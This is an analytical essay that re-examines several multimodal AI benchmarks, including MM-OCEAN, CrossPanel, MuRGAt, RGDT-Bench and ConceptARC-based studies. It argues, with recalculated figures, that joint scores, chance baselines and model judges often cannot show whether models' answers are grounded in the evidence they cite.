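The share of passing clips would be lower if right ratings clustered on easy clips. For instance, a clip on which the crowd's impression is "medium" for all five traits is easy for a model that favours "medium". At the extreme, a model gets either all five traits right or all five wrong on each clip, and the share of passing clips falls to its plain accuracy, which is 64% for Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows how much this clustering affects the comparison that Kang and colleagues leave out, the pass rate on cues when the rating fails.

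| Model | Cues pass when rating passes (published) | Cues pass when rating fails, if traits are independent | Cues pass when rating fails, if all five stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 76% | 62% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 70.2% | 70% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 30.3% | 24% | 21% |

With complete bunching, the two strongest models would find the cues 23 percentage points more often on clips they rate correctly than on clips they rate incorrectly. That relationship would be far weaker than Model A's, which found the cue on 75% of the items it got right and 12.5% of those it got wrong. The published figures therefore fit anything from no relationship between correct ratings and cue retrieval to a moderate one, so they can't support a claim that the two are unrelated or that they are closely related.

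Each mark covers a whole clip, so the marks may also hide a relationship between the cues a model notices and the ratings it gives. For example, a model can rate a speaker high on agreeableness because of his raised eyebrows and correctly answer the question about them, but still fail either mark because of other traits or other moments in the clip.

Per-clip data would settle much of this, and Kang and colleagues say they will release each model's three scores on every clip. Anyone could then fill in the eight cells and compare a model's cue success on clips it rated correctly with its success on clips it rated incorrectly. With 1,104 clips, that difference would have a margin of error of 5 or 6 points either way. A positive difference could still arise because some clips are easy in every respect. Among the ten models with the best holistic rates, the average rank correlation between two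 models' scores on the same clips is 0.56 for ratings and 0.39 for cue questions, so some clips are clearly easier than others.

The better test needs the individual answers and the trait each question concerns. Suppose a model rates a speaker correctly on agreeableness and wrongly on openness. If its ratings depend on the cues, it should do better on the question about agreeableness than on the one about openness. Both questions are about the same clip, so the clip's overall difficulty could not explain the difference.

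### Scores that need no evidence

The program that answers "medium" for every trait gets 47.5% of the ratings right and passes the rating mark on about 45% of clips. If it also guesses on the cue questions, its chance of passing on cues depends on how many questions the clip has left after filtering. Kang and colleagues dropped clips with fewer than three, so each remaining clip has three to seven.

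| Questions on the clip | Right answers needed | Chance that a guesser passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 2 | 13.2% |
| 5 | 3 | 3.5% |
| 6 | 3 | 6.2% |
| 7 | 4 | 1.8% |

The chance of passing varies unevenly with the number of questions because the pass mark is half that number, rounded up. In the appendix, Kang and colleagues give the pass mark as four questions out of seven, which applies only to clips that kept all seven questions.

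This program would have a prejudice rate between 87% and 98%, depending on the mix of clips. GPT-4o-mini's rate is 87.9% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's is 86.3%. Both models do hardly better than guessing on cues, and their rates give no reason to think that either is unusually prone to prejudging people.

A program that always gave the same answer would have an integration-failure rate of about 55%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate is 59.0%, so when it finds the cues, it rates the speaker correctly less often than that program would.

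The floor also changes how the ratings compare. On a scale where rating everything "medium" scores 0 and rating perfectly scores 1, Gemini 3 Flash gets 0.32, GPT-5.5 gets 0.16 and GPT-4o gets 0.11. Gemini 3 Flash is twice as far above the floor as GPT-5.5, though their raw scores differ by only 8.1 percentage points (64.1% and 56.0%).

### Pass marks and the spread between models

When Kang and colleagues varied the three pass marks, the order of the models changed little. The rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.925, and the same three proprietary and three open models led in 21 of the 27 combinations. The leaders changed only when an explanation needed 8 out of 10 to pass. At that mark, the best holistic rate falls to about 4.7%.

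Many explanations score close to 7, so changing the pass mark slightly would reclassify many clips. Changing the judge could do the same. On a sample of 200 clips, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored explanations about a point lower on average than GPT-4o-mini, the judge used for the published rates, so a pass mark of 7 with Gemini is roughly as strict as 8 with GPT-4o-mini.

For cues, the sweep changes the pass requirement less than it appears to, because different thresholds can require the same number of right answers. On a clip with five questions, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 both require three right answers, and on a clip with four, 0.4 and 0.5 both require two.

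Kang and colleagues recommend the holistic rate partly because it separates models sharply. They measure this by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which is 0.93 for the holistic rate, 0.36 for cue questions, 0.16 for explanations and 0.13 for ratings. Much of that spread arises because the differences between models on the three sub-skills multiply. Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate on ratings is 1.3 times GPT-4o's. Among clips with a passing rating, its pass rate is 2.7 times as high on cues and 2.3 times as high on explanations. The product of these ratios is about 8, close to the 7.4-fold difference between the reported holistic rates.

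Raising a single score to the third power has a similar effect. The two models' accuracies on cue questions differ by a factor of 2.1, and the cubes of those accuracies differ by a factor of 9, though cubing adds no information about the models. Ranking models by holistic rate also gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the plain average of the three task scores (correlation 0.97). The lowest holistic rates rest on very few successes, about three clips for GPT-4o-mini (0.3%) and one for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.1%).

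Kang and colleagues present Gemma-4-31B as a case where the joint rate does add information. Gemma ranks fifth by plain average but ties for 13th by holistic rate, and they conclude that it gets ratings and cues right on different videos. Its prejudice rate contradicts this, because the cues pass on 70.2% of the clips that Gemma rates correctly. For GPT-5.4 that share is slightly lower, at 67.0%, yet its holistic rate is 17.9%, compared with Gemma's 11.3%.

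Gemma falls behind on explanations, which fail on 75.4% of the clips it rates correctly, compared with 46.1% for GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.4's failure rate, Gemma's expected holistic rate would be about 23%, enough for fourth place. The judge's average scores for the two models, 6.02 and 6.48, are only half a point apart, but with a pass mark of 7, their failure rates differ by 29 points. Gemma's actual holistic rate is slightly above the 10.5% expected if its successes on the sub-skills were unrelated. It would have been below 10.5% if those successes tended to fall on different clips.

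### From a failed cue question to an ungrounded rating

Suppose that better data did show a clear relationship. Calling a particular rating ungrounded because the model failed the cue questions would still take four assumptions:

1. The questions concern cues that matter for the rating.
2. A wrong answer means that the model did not perceive the cue.
3. The model perceives the same things when it rates the speaker as when it answers the questions.
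4. No other cue was enough to justify the rating.

Whether a cue matters depends on how the ratings were made. *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (2019) reports that strangers compared clips two at a time, and *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (2020) adds that a single annotator judged each pair. A statistical model turned these choices into a score between 0 and 1 for each trait, and Kang and colleagues divided the scores into five levels. The raters did not choose a level such as "high agreeableness" or name a gesture.

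*An Open-source Benchmark of Deep Learning Models* (2022) cautions that these annotators may have brought preconceptions about gender and ethnicity, and that a system trained on their labels may learn the same patterns. A model could then match the annotators' ratings by reproducing their preconceptions. "Prejudice" would be the right word for such a rating, but the model might still have detected every gesture in the clip and answered every cue question correctly.

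A model can also perceive an event correctly and still answer wrong. One spatial question gives a time of 12.6 seconds and a box whose corner is at x = 0.296, y = 0.657, and asks what is happening inside the box. The keyed answer is a slightly open mouth used for emphasis, and one of the wrong options is a chewing jaw. A model that saw the man speak but misplaced the box would fail.

Other questions depend on interpretation. The answer key describes the man's emotional state between 1.9 and 8.4 seconds as mild anticipation with a readiness to act, not "quiet confidence" with some curiosity, and cites his tightened lips as evidence. Yet for the micro-expression question on the same clip, the key rules out three intervals within that period because his face shows only a neutral baseline there. A model that detects the tightened lips therefore has some grounds for rejecting one of the two answers.

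The assumption about shared perception is hard to check from outside the model. In the rating task, a model makes five judgements about a whole clip, while a cue question often points to a particular interval. A model may detect the raised eyebrows at 12 seconds when a question points to that moment, even if it ignored them when rating the speaker. Passing the cue test would then overstate how well grounded the rating was. Failing it can understate the grounding if a gesture contributed to the model's general impression but the model can't say when it occurred.

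Other cues are usually available. The released clips have about 12 checked observations each, covering the face, movement, sound and background. According to the answer key, nothing else in the clip of the man in the agreeableness example strongly supports a high rating. But Kang and colleagues report no experiment in which viewers rated him without that gesture, so another cue, such as a friendly voice, might have been enough.

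Kang and colleagues concede part of this in their notes on responsible use, where they write that a high prejudice rate may partly reflect the choice of cues and wrong options rather than a general inability to ground judgements in behaviour. They state the result in the abstract without that qualification.

### When a test can tell a shortcut from the skill

More clips would not resolve some of these doubts, because they concern the kind of observation rather than the number. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit for this problem that requires no model. The evaluator lists the ways a system might behave, marks which have the property of interest, and works out what the test would record for each. If a behaviour with the property and one without it would produce identical records, the two collide, and no analysis of the records can tell them apart. The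 property is *identifiable* when there are no such collisions.

The audit uses small logic puzzles in which a statement is true, false or undetermined, and a solver computes the right answer. Each puzzle has an original version, a "target" edit that changes the right answer and a "sham" edit that leaves it alone. The three answers can be assigned to the letters A, B and C in six ways. The model's choice can be read as either the letter it writes or the letter to which it gives the highest probability. That makes 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 possible observations per puzzle.

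The property of interest is answering correctly and changing the answer when, and only when, the logic requires it. Luo and colleagues define one ideal behaviour with this property and six impostors without it. One impostor repeats its original answer after every edit, another changes its answer after any edit, and a third always gives the same letter. A fourth follows the logic only under some assignments of letters. Whether the last two succeed depends on how the evaluator reads the answer.

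| What the test records | Observations per puzzle | Impostors that look identical to the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Original version only | 1 | 6 |
| Original version, all letter assignments, both readings | 12 | 4 |
| Original and target edit | 2 | 3 |
| Original, target and sham edits | 3 | 2 |
| All three versions, both readings | 6 | 1 |
| All three versions, all letter assignments, both readings | 36 | 0 |

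An ordinary accuracy test corresponds to the top rows. The kind of observation matters more than the number of observations. Asking the original question in 12 ways leaves four impostors undetected, while two observations that include the target edit leave only three.

A test doesn't need all 36 observations either. Luo and colleagues searched for the smallest sufficient set and found 26 pairs that work. Each pair combines a written answer to a target edit with a probability reading on a sham edit. They note that the result holds only for these seven behaviours. An eighth, such as memorising the two chosen puzzles, could require more observations.

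They also tested two older models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which answered 62.0% of the original puzzles correctly. In only 32.4% of cases were the models right on the original, right after the target edit and steady after the sham edit. Part of this gap again arises because the joint score requires all three results at once. If the models were also right on 62% of the target edits, independently of their success on the originals, and always steady after the sham edits, the joint rate would be 0.62 × 0.62, or about 38%.

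An earlier pilot is more informative because it separates the conditions. When the models had answered the original correctly, they followed the target edit 16.8% of the time and kept their answer under the sham edit 91.8% of the time. They mostly repeated their original answers. But every target edit changed the right answer to "unknown", so a reluctance to say "unknown" could have produced the same pattern. The target and sham edits also differed in length and wording, so comparing them can't isolate a response to the logic.

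The pilot also shows how a failed question can give a misleading picture of a model's ability. When the models had to write a letter, only 45.6% of their individual answers were usable, against 99.4% when Luo and colleagues compared probabilities instead. Whenever both methods gave a usable answer, the answers agreed. The models failed at the format rather than the reasoning, but a benchmark that recorded only written letters would have counted these failures as wrong answers.

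Collisions also occur in tests of AI agents. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examines a task in which an agent should search for the smallest sorting network for 16 inputs, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any 16 numbers in order. The task's metadata refers to a known network with 60 comparisons, which is also publicly documented. The agent produced that network and received full reward. An agent that had found it by searching would have received the same reward, so the score can't show whether this one searched. The suggested fix is to use a new instance with no published solution.

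The same audit, applied informally to MM-OCEAN, shows that models can reach its best cell for different reasons. One model might rate a speaker from his gestures and report them when asked. Another might rate him from his clothes but still identify a gesture when asked about it separately. If both match the crowd's rating and write an explanation that cites the gestures, they pass all three components and count equally towards holistic grounding. Telling them apart would require at least one version of the clip with different gestures but the same clothes.

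## Checking the facts stated in a single response

An evaluator who uses MM-OCEAN's cue questions has to assume that a model perceives the same things when it answers them as when it rates the speaker. The evaluator can avoid that assumption by checking the evidence a model states in the same response as its answer. There is then no follow-up question that could point the model to something it had ignored. However, the evaluator can check only the evidence that the model wrote down.

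*CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen et al., 2026) applies this design to scientific figures. Its benchmark has 2,650 four-option multiple-choice questions about multi-panel figures, mostly from biology, medicine, materials science and chemistry. In 495 of the questions, the model combines observations that it can look up in any order, such as the values for two named samples. In the other 2,155, one finding determines where the model has to look next. For instance, it has to pick a study arm by its sensory results at six months, then read that arm's median motor result at twelve months. All 15 models tested do worse on these dependent questions.

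### Four facts about a figure

For 251 of the questions, Lu and colleagues audited every model's response, 3,765 in all. The prompt had asked for a brief explanation and a choice. A model judge, GPT-6 Astra, compared each response with the figure and a reference record on four facts:

- *Object*: does the response select the right thing, such as the right study arm?
- *Condition*: does it use the right treatment, time or rule of comparison?
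- *Binding*: does it connect the selected object to the matching evidence in another panel?
- *Query*: does it read, compare or calculate correctly at that place?

The judge assesses binding and query at whatever object the response selected, even if that object is wrong. In one response, Qwen3.5-35B picked the human group instead of the mouse group the question required, then correctly found the longest bar in the human group's plot, so only the object was wrong. In another, it found the right material and series of measurements but put the loss of sharp peaks at 150–200°C instead of 200–230°C, which is a query error. Query errors are the most common kind for every model.

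Each fact gets one of four labels: supported, explicit error, unshown (the response doesn't mention it) or unresolved. Let A be 1 if a response's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The two main scores are then

joint correctness = average over all responses of A × [1 if all four facts are supported, otherwise 0]

error rate among correct answers = (right answers with at least one explicit error) ÷ (all right answers)

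The error rate ranges from 8.42% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 56.64% for Molmo2-8B. Gemini answered 190 of the 251 questions correctly, or 75.70%. Sixteen of those answers came with an explicit error, and eight more had no explicit error but lacked full support. The remaining 166 answers give it a joint correctness of 66.14%.

Lucky guesses could account for much of this. If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, it makes one lucky guess for every three wrong answers on average. At that rate, Gemini's 61 wrong answers would come with about 20 lucky ones. Subtracting those from its 190 correct answers leaves 170, close to the 166 that passed the audit. The counts below are derived from the percentages in Lu and colleagues' results, and the last column is a new calculation.

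| Model | Right answers | With an explicit error | Incompletely supported | Fully supported | Right answers minus expected lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 190 | 16 | 8 | 166 | 170 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 181 | 34 | 3 | 144 | 158 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 179 | 19 | 3 | 157 | 155 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 135 | 28 | 17 | 90 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 133 | 33 | 6 | 94 | 94 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 132 | 36 | 4 | 92 | 92 |
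| Molmo2-8B | 113 | 64 | 13 | 36 | 67 |

For eight of the 15 models, the guess correction comes within four responses of the audited count. The audit also identifies which answers lack support, while the correction only estimates how many there are. Guessing alone doesn't explain the weakest models' results. Molmo2-8B has 31 fewer fully supported answers than the correction predicts, so it must often have reached the right option from faulty readings, perhaps by elimination.

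Facts and answers are also right together far more often than in MM-OCEAN, where the joint rates were close to the independence baseline. If Gemini's four facts and its answer were unrelated, all five would be right in about 45% of responses, but they are all right in 66%. A higher rate is expected when the answer and evidence belong to the same reasoning, since a misread value tends to lead to the wrong option. The judge may also have been more lenient towards evidence that accompanied a right answer. Lu and colleagues do not report in their main text how often people agree with the judge's labels.

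The paper highlights a reversal in the ranking of two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats GPT-5.4 mini on answers, 72.11% to 71.31%, but loses on joint correctness, 57.37% to 62.55%. However, DeepSeek's lead on answers is just two questions, and on the full set of 2,650 questions GPT-5.4 mini leads on answers, 67.62% to 63.85%. A longer accuracy test would therefore have put the two in the same order as the audit did. Across all 15 models, the rankings by answers and by joint correctness have a correlation of 0.95. The error counts are more informative about these two models. DeepSeek made explicit errors in 34 of its 181 right answers and GPT-5.4 mini in 19 of its 179, a gap that is less likely to be due to chance.

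### Omitted evidence and wrong evidence

Anyone can confirm an explicit error by checking it against the figure. An omission contradicts nothing in the figure, so a reader can't tell whether the model missed the fact or left it out because the prompt asked for a brief explanation. If Lu and colleagues had counted Gemini's eight incompletely supported answers as errors, its error rate would have risen from 8.4% to 12.6%, and the scoring would have favored models that write at length.

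Ignoring omissions altogether would favor models that state fewer facts. A model that gave only its answers would have an error rate of zero, but its joint correctness would also be zero, so the two scores need to be read together. Among right answers, Qwen2.5-VL-72B has fewer explicit errors than Ministral-3-14B (28 against 36), which makes its evidence look more reliable. But it also has more incompletely supported answers (17 against 4) and slightly fewer fully supported ones.

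The same distinction matters for citations. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, present MuRGAt, a benchmark in which models answer questions about videos and cite a time and a source (picture or sound) for every claim that a viewer could check. An automatic pipeline picks out the checkable sentences, splits the cited ones into single facts and compares each fact with the cited segments. It produces three scores:

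- coverage = checkable sentences with a citation ÷ all checkable sentences
- attribution = the harmonic mean of recall (the share of facts that their citations fully support) and precision (the share of citations that are relevant)
- MuRGAt score = coverage × attribution

On a set of questions that require reasoning about material such as plots, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro both got 86.0% of answers right, but their MuRGAt scores were 56.9 and 41.8. Pro's coverage was much lower than Flash's, at 63.4 against 88.2, while its attribution was slightly higher, at 67.3 against 64.5. Pro left out more citations, but those it gave were at least as good. These scores suggest a different explanation from the one Wan and colleagues give, which is that stronger models often answer from stored knowledge and invent citations to support the answer.

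Asking a model for evidence can also change its answers. When citations were required, Qwen3-VL-Thinking's accuracy on the same questions rose from 51% to 60%, while Qwen3-Omni-Instruct's fell from 45% to 40%. Each figure is based on about 100 questions, so the smaller shifts may be noise. Still, an audit of explanations only covers how a model behaves when it has to explain itself, and the model may answer differently when it doesn't.

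### Hints and image tiles

If the audit separates looking in the wrong place from misreading the right one, different kinds of help should fix the two failures. Lu and colleagues tested this on 57 questions with two kinds of help. One was a hint that identified the relevant object and conditions but not the value the model had to read. The other was a set of "tiles", four overlapping enlargements of the figure. Each model answered with the hint, the tiles, both or neither, and got a generic reminder whenever the hint was absent. Success meant reading the correct value at the correct place.

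Qwen3.5-35B succeeded on 29 questions without help and on 42 with the hint, a gain of 22.81 percentage points (95% interval 10.53 to 36.84). Its final answers improved by 14.04 points (3.51 to 24.56). With the tiles alone, it succeeded on only 30 questions. With both the hint and the tiles, it succeeded on 39, three fewer than with the hint alone, but the interval for that difference includes zero (−15.79 to 5.26 points).

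Part of the gain is automatic, because success requires the right target and the hint names it. But the hint doesn't supply the value, so the additional successes show that Qwen3.5-35B could read the values on those questions and had previously failed to find them. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B needed both the hint and the tiles. The hint raised its successful readings from 25 to 32 but left its right answers at 32. Adding the tiles raised successful readings to 36 and right answers to 39. On the question about study arms, the hint led it to the right arm, but it misread the motor median as roughly zero. With the tiles as well, it correctly read about 0.5.

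The experiment supports the audit's diagnosis of failures. It provides less evidence about right answers, because it does not test whether a model that answered correctly without help relied on the facts it stated.

### Decisions under written rules

In a legal or administrative decision, a model can leave out required grounds and still give a valid argument. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies such decisions about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions. Each prompt supplies rules and the facts of a case, and the model reasons in writing before it decides. Six open models each answered 904 prompts 16 times, giving 86,784 responses.

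In one example, a model correctly rejects a claim because of a missed deadline. But the claimant had a valid waiver of the deadline, and the proper ground for rejection is a lack of coverage. Zhao and colleagues call the stated support for a decision its *warrant*, a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. A warrant is complete if it passes five checks against the same reference:

1. Rule use: each judgement rests on the rules that govern it.
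2. Condition: the response states every required condition and judges it as the reference does.
3. Evidence: the facts of the case support those judgements.
4. Aggregation: the response combines all the required judgements by the prescribed logic.
5. Outcome: the final decision is right.

Without access to the reference, a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, extracts the claims in each response. A fixed program then compares these claims with the reference, so the language model never judges whether a warrant is complete. The table shows the results as percentages averaged over task types.

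| Model | Right decisions without a complete warrant | The same, ignoring aggregation | Right decisions | Complete warrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 76.7 | 73.6 | 43.9 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 48.8 | 46.6 | 49.1 | 26.1 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 36.7 | 32.2 | 74.4 | 47.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.9 | 22.1 | 77.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.4 | 22.2 | 83.8 | 63.5 |
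| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.8 | 17.5 | 87.7 | 66.6 |
| Mean | 40.2 | 35.7 | 69.4 | 45.2 |

The weakest model raises the mean to 40.2%, while the other five average about 33%. On the same cases, supplying longer excerpts from the original documents lowered the share of complete warrants by 6.67 percentage points on average, with a drop in 11 of 12 comparisons.

An incomplete warrant is often still correct. In one contract case, gpt-oss-120B judged all three required conditions correctly and with proper evidence. It then rejected the hypothesis because the contract contradicted one condition, which was enough under the stated rule. The program marked the warrant incomplete because the final step mentioned only one of the three conditions, although the argument is valid by ordinary standards.

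Zhao and colleagues tested how much this strictness matters by dropping the aggregation check, and the mean fell only to 35.7%. But the condition check is strict in the same way. A model that stops after finding the decisive contradiction still fails for leaving out the other conditions, although the prompts did not always ask it to cover every condition. The 35.7% therefore still includes short but valid arguments along with bad ones.

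The automatic labels are also stricter than human reviewers working to the same requirements. On 360 responses, the two agreed 84.2% of the time. Of the warrants that the program called complete, the reviewers accepted 92.7%, but the program recognised only 78.5% of those that the reviewers called complete. If these rates held for the whole collection, the share of right decisions without a complete warrant would be about 29%:

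1 − (0.598 × 0.927 ÷ 0.785) ≈ 0.29

This is a rough estimate, since the reviewed responses came from preset groups and may not be representative.

Other evaluators had trouble reproducing the labels without the reference. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 language-model judges and three trained scoring models on correct decisions. Given a complete warrant and an incomplete one, the best of the 17 scored the complete one higher 57.69% of the time (chance is 50%). Some of the disagreement with the labels comes from different standards, because the language-model judges were told to allow harmless omissions. A scoring model that Zhao and colleagues trained on the labels reached 69.24%.

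### Dividing the blame

Of the incomplete warrants behind right decisions, 35.9% fail in more than one layer. Zhao and colleagues give each such response one unit of blame and divide it equally among the layers the response fails, so a response that fails on evidence and aggregation adds half a unit to each. They leave out the outcome check because the decisions are right.

| Layer | Responses that fail it (%) | Responses that fail only this layer (%) | Share of blame (%) |
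|---|---|---|---|
| Rule use | 44.5 | 31.8 | 36.4 |
| Condition | 32.3 | 2.8 | 15.2 |
| Evidence | 33.9 | 20.0 | 25.2 |
| Aggregation | 41.6 | 9.5 | 23.2 |

The first column adds up to more than 100% because some responses fail more than one layer. Condition failures rarely occur alone. Of the 391 responses that left out a required condition, 385 also failed another layer, as did 1,088 of the 1,237 that judged a condition wrongly. Much of this overlap follows from how the checks are defined. A response that never states a condition can't include it in the final step, so a single omission normally fails both the condition check and the aggregation check.

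Dividing the blame equally may understate the importance of conditions, which are involved in nearly a third of the incomplete warrants but get only 15.2% of the blame. If a missing condition caused the aggregation failure, repairing the condition would fix both. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that the shares locate weaknesses rather than isolate causes. Wrong judgements of a condition were about three times as common as missing conditions, so omissions alone can't explain the failures in that layer.

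### A wrong explanation with a sound basis

A false statement in a response doesn't prove that the model reached its answer through bad reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 to get the correct perimeter without ever mentioning the correction.

Models can often reach the right answer despite an error in their written reasoning when researchers plant the error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this on school mathematics problems. Models from the R1 family reached the right answer while leaving the planted error in place in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. The models may have detected the error and corrected it without writing the correction down, or they may have solved the problem again without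 using the flawed reasoning. A fact-by-fact audit would record both cases the same way, as a right answer with an explicit error.

Many errors also have little bearing on the conclusion. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 responses that contained a reasoning error but reached the right answer, and finds that only two lacked a valid argument for that answer. In one of the two, the model was asked whether the resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is placed on a violin's bridge. It answered "down" and gave the decrease in amplitude as the reason. The frequency does fall, but because the mute adds mass.

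CrossPanel partly answers this objection because its judge marks only facts that the question requires, so a stray false remark should not count. But a model can get a required fact slightly wrong and still have good grounds for its answer. For example, InternVL3.5-38B correctly named a molecular state but gave the change in its population as about −10 percentage points instead of −6. A rough reading of the plot may have been enough to find the right state, and calling that answer ungrounded would be too harsh.

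Lu and colleagues also have some evidence that the written explanation contributes to the answer. Qwen3.5-35B answered 48.2% of 247 questions correctly when asked for the answer only, and 67.6% when it gave a brief explanation. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the difference was only about three points (34.8% against 38.1%). Writing an explanation helps Qwen, but the comparison doesn't show that any particular false statement affected its choice.

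Zhao and colleagues instead distinguish the support that a response states from the factors that caused its decision, and they measure only the stated support. This is a good reply for decisions made under rules. If a model rejects a claim for a missed deadline despite a waiver, the decision is defective even if lack of coverage was what caused the rejection. The stated ground is also the one the claimant can check and appeal against.

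That reply does not help with the opposite case, in which the stated evidence is correct but the model did not use it. Some models in MuRGAt can process pictures but not sound, yet up to 31.6% of their citations were to the audio track. If the audio track contains the claim, such a citation passes the check even though the model could not process the sound. An evaluator would have to change the audio track to find out whether an answer depends on it.

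## Letting a judge score the reasoning

CrossPanel's judge compares four named facts with a figure. For many tasks nobody can list the required facts in advance, so evaluators have a model judge grade the reasoning as a whole and keep that grade separate from the answer score. This takes little effort and fits almost any task. However, the judge may already have the right answer, work it out, or favour reasoning that reaches the answer it predicted, so the reasoning grade can partly repeat the answer score.

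*Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks* grades a model's explanation of each multiple-choice option as well as its answer, and tells the model in the prompt that its reasoning counts. It reports significant drops in performance. If a pass requires both, the score can't be higher than accuracy alone, so some drop is expected.

### A mismatch that can go either way

*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, uses ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about simple abstract concepts. Each puzzle shows three examples of a change to a grid of cells, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. According to *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), these puzzles are better suited to this than the harder ARC puzzles, which often combine several concepts and so make it difficult to tell which ones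 a solver has grasped.

A solver model attempted 160 puzzles three times each. A separate judge read only the reasoning and scored whether it showed an understanding of the concept. In 38% of the 480 attempts, or about 182, the judge's score and the answer disagreed. This total combines right answers from flawed reasoning with wrong answers from sound reasoning, so it isn't the share of lucky answers. Two more figures would fix the split. If *a* is the share of right answers, *s* the share of attempts with sound reasoning and *m* the total mismatch, then

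right answer, flawed reasoning = (m + a − s) ÷ 2

wrong answer, sound reasoning = (m − a + s) ÷ 2

If 38% of attempts had either a right answer with flawed reasoning or a wrong answer with sound reasoning, the split between the two kinds would depend on how many answers were right and how much of the reasoning was sound. If both shares were 60%, each kind would make up 19% of attempts. With 70% right and 40% sound, 34% of attempts would be right answers with flawed reasoning, nearly half of all right answers. With 40% right and 70% sound, the figure would be 4%.

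Whether a 38% mismatch is high also depends on how often the answers are right and how often the reasoning is sound. If both rates were 60%, unrelated scores would disagree on 48% of attempts, so a 38% mismatch would show that sound reasoning and right answers tend to go together. If both were 80%, unrelated scores would disagree on only 32%, which is less than the observed mismatch. The judge's mistakes also add mismatches. Even if answers and reasoning always succeeded or failed together, a judge that misread one trace in ten would produce a 10% mismatch. The study also found 34% inconsistency across repeated attempts, so one attempt is weak evidence about whether a model understands a concept.

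Work on other puzzles shows both kinds of mismatch. *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 83 of 400 ARC puzzles. A qualitative review found that for 35 of the 83 (42%), the process it described could not have led to the right grid. The researchers also tested the model on 100 variants of each solved puzzle, and it scored above 60% on the variants of only eight. It therefore scored 60% or less on the variants of at least 40 of the 48 puzzles it had explained acceptably, so an acceptable explanation did not guarantee that it could apply the rule again.

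*Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* documents the opposite mismatch, in which correct reasoning is followed by a wrong answer. It gives familiar logical operators such as "and" and "or" unfamiliar names and chains them together, so every step can be verified. At a depth of seven steps, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 31 wrong answers, all after correct reasoning. Where this pattern is common, a count that pools both kinds of mismatch could consist mostly of errors in stating the final answer.

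### What MM-OCEAN's judge knows

The explanation score in MM-OCEAN overlaps with the rating score by design. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, receives the model's observations and rationale, the crowd's trait level and the list of checked observations for the clip. The judge doesn't see the video, so it can't tell an invented cue from a real one missing from the list.

Kang and colleagues tested whether the judge was only scoring fluency. They compared its average scores for explanations of right and wrong ratings. For all 27 models, the average was lower for wrong ratings, by 2.1 to 3.4 points on the ten-point scale, and the drop varied little between models (standard deviation 0.27). They conclude that the judge's scores reflect correctness rather than style.

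The result rules out a judge that responds to style alone. But because the prompt states the correct level, a judge could produce the same drop by comparing two labels and marking down every mismatch, without weighing the argument.

Wrong ratings may also come with worse reasons, which would justify some of the drop. But showing the judge the crowd's level seems to matter a good deal. About four in five wrong ratings miss by a single level, so the roughly three-point penalty often applies to an argument for "high" when the crowd's average impression was "medium". The drop is also similar for weak and strong models, at 3.10 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.78 for GPT-5.5. Running the judge again without the crowd's level would show how much of the drop remains.

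The overlap affects how the models compare. The judge scores each trait's explanation separately, and the published averages are consistent with grouping those scores by whether the trait's rating was right. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gets 50.6% of ratings right, and its explanations average 7.99 for right ratings and 5.00 for wrong ones. Weighting these averages by its accuracy gives 6.51, which matches its overall score. The last column below is a new calculation of each model's score if half of its ratings were right.

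| Model | Ratings right (%) | Score when rating is right | Score when rating is wrong | Overall score | Score with half of ratings right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.1 | 7.74 | 4.74 | 6.65 | 6.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0 | 7.87 | 5.09 | 6.65 | 6.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.6 | 7.99 | 5.00 | 6.51 | 6.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7 | 8.07 | 4.99 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1 | 8.03 | 5.13 | 6.37 | 6.58 |

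Among these five, Gemini 3 Flash ties for first on overall explanation score but comes last when rating accuracy is held equal, while Gemini 2.5 Flash moves from last to first. Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations score higher than Gemini 3 Flash's both when the rating is right and when it is wrong, and its overall score is lower only because more of its ratings are wrong. This doesn't prove that it explains better, since a weaker rater's right ratings may be the easy ones, which are also easier to explain. But the overall explanation score depends partly on rating accuracy, so it can't serve as a separate measure of reasoning.

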